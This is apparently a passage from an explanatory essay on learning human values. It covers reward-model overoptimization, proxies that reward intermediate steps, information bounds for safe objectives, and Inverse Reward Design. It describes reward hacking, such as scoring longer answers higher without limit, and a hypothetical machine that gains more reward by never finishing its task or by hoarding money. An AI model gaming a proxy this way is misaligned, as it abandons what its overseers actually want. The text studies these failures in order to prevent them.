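Between 40 and 60, the rules differ by at most about 0.04. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that changes the probability of a choice by about one percentage point. Even if every comparison used the most informative pair in this range, the learner would need about 30,000 to favour one rule over the other by 1,000 to 1. Near zero, the outcome is a modest loss under one rule and a catastrophe under the other. Which rule the learner favours depends on its prior, and the shorter formula isn't necessarily the safer one.

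Gao and colleagues give a more familiar example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't eliminate the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

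An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives a small reward to something people want only as a means. Suppose a machine earns 100 points for reaching the real goal but is then out of action for a long time, while it earns 5 points per turn for staying at a useful intermediate step. If reaching the goal and getting back takes more than 20 turns, the machine earns more by never finishing. Similarly, a learner that saw people working for money might conclude that money has a little value of its own and accumulate it indefinitely.

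Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that almost any fixed objective about outcomes is dangerous for a very capable machine to pursue. They prove a lower limit on how many bits of information about people's true preferences a safe proxy must contain. Suppose true value runs from −1 to 1, anything below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe, and optimizing an unrelated objective would give about 0.01. If even a capable machine has at most a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about any particular outcome, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

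The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so no learner could generalize from one to another. This comes close to assuming that morality has no pattern. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes in the same group have the same value. They expect the limit to stay enormous, but that depends on the groups. If "people are alive and free" counted as one group, and a capable machine could nearly always bring it about, the limit would drop to about 2.3 bits. The theorem is a strong argument against short objectives only if human values need a very long description, even in the learner's own concepts. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy with very little information can still do some good if the machine optimizes it only weakly.

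### Acting on a spread of hypotheses

A learner with a simplicity prior doesn't have to act on the simplest hypothesis, because it can weigh all the hypotheses by their probabilities. Suppose the learner is 90 per cent sure that value is ln a and gives a 10 per cent probability to ln a + ln b. If it acts only on the more likely hypothesis, it leaves nothing for b. If it averages the two by probability, it maximises ln a + 0.1 ln b and keeps about 9 of the 100 units for b. A more cautious learner could compare each action's results with the starting point under both hypotheses, then choose the action with the best worst case. It would keep 50 units for b.

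| How the learner acts | b | Value if only a matters | Value if b matters too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the world as it is | 50 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Follows the likeliest hypothesis | 0 | 4.6 | falls without limit |
| Maximises the average | 9 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Maximises the worst case | 50 | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Averaging loses only 0.1 if b does not matter, and it avoids disaster if b does. But the protection depends on how strong the prior is. If the second hypothesis has probability w, the learner keeps 100w/(1 + w) units for b, so once w is small, each extra bit of description length roughly halves b's share. If the second hypothesis were 20 bits longer than its rival and had no evidence in its favour, the learner would keep about a ten-thousandth of a unit for b.

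The protection also depends on diminishing returns. If square roots replace the logarithms, maximizing the average leaves only 1 unit for b, and if the hypotheses are a and a + b, it leaves none. Averaging also requires a common scale. If the second hypothesis were ln a + 10 ln b, still with 10 per cent probability, b would get half the budget, and choices between outcomes don't show how to compare the hypotheses' scales.

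### Treating a stated objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this idea to reward functions that people write themselves. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there. The robot should therefore treat the reward as evidence about what she wants in those situations, and should not take it literally everywhere. Formally,

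P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is how much true reward a robot following the written reward would earn in the designer's test environment, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards.

Their test environment was a grid of dirt and grass with a target to reach. The grid had no lava, and the designer never thought of it. A reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour there, so we can't tell from her reward whether she minds lava. When lava appeared in new grids, robots that took the reward literally sometimes drove through it. Robots that considered the range of possible rewards and planned for the worst case mostly went round it. They did less well when they saw the ground only through a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

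The robot had to plan for the worst case because the rewards in this experiment were weighted sums of features. Averaging weighted sums gives another weighted sum, so a robot that maximised the average reward would have been no more cautious than one with a single reward function.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, points out that the set of possible true rewards need not be the same as the set of rewards a designer might write. So even when people give a machine a short objective, the machine's prior can include much longer accounts of what they meant by it.

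Caution also has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The result also depends on the point of comparison, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to define a cautious plan. Considering too many hypotheses can also keep the machine from acting. If a is bad under one of them, any increase in a looks harmful in the worst case, so the cautious learner in the example would leave a at 10. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair is such a hypothesis, and it adds only two minus signs to the description. A cautious learner therefore still needs a prior, or some other reason to ignore such hypotheses.

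The most serious objection is that caution fails if none of the learner's hypotheses includes the true value. If every hypothesis in the example valued only a, then following the most likely one, averaging them and planning for the worst case would all leave b with nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that represents terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. No weighted sum of the three colours is likely to match what its designer wants, so caution about the weights would not help. A learner could add a general hypothesis that something outside its other hypotheses matters, and avoid large changes for that reason. But it would still need some way to measure change, and a learner with no concept of b might not detect that b was disappearing.
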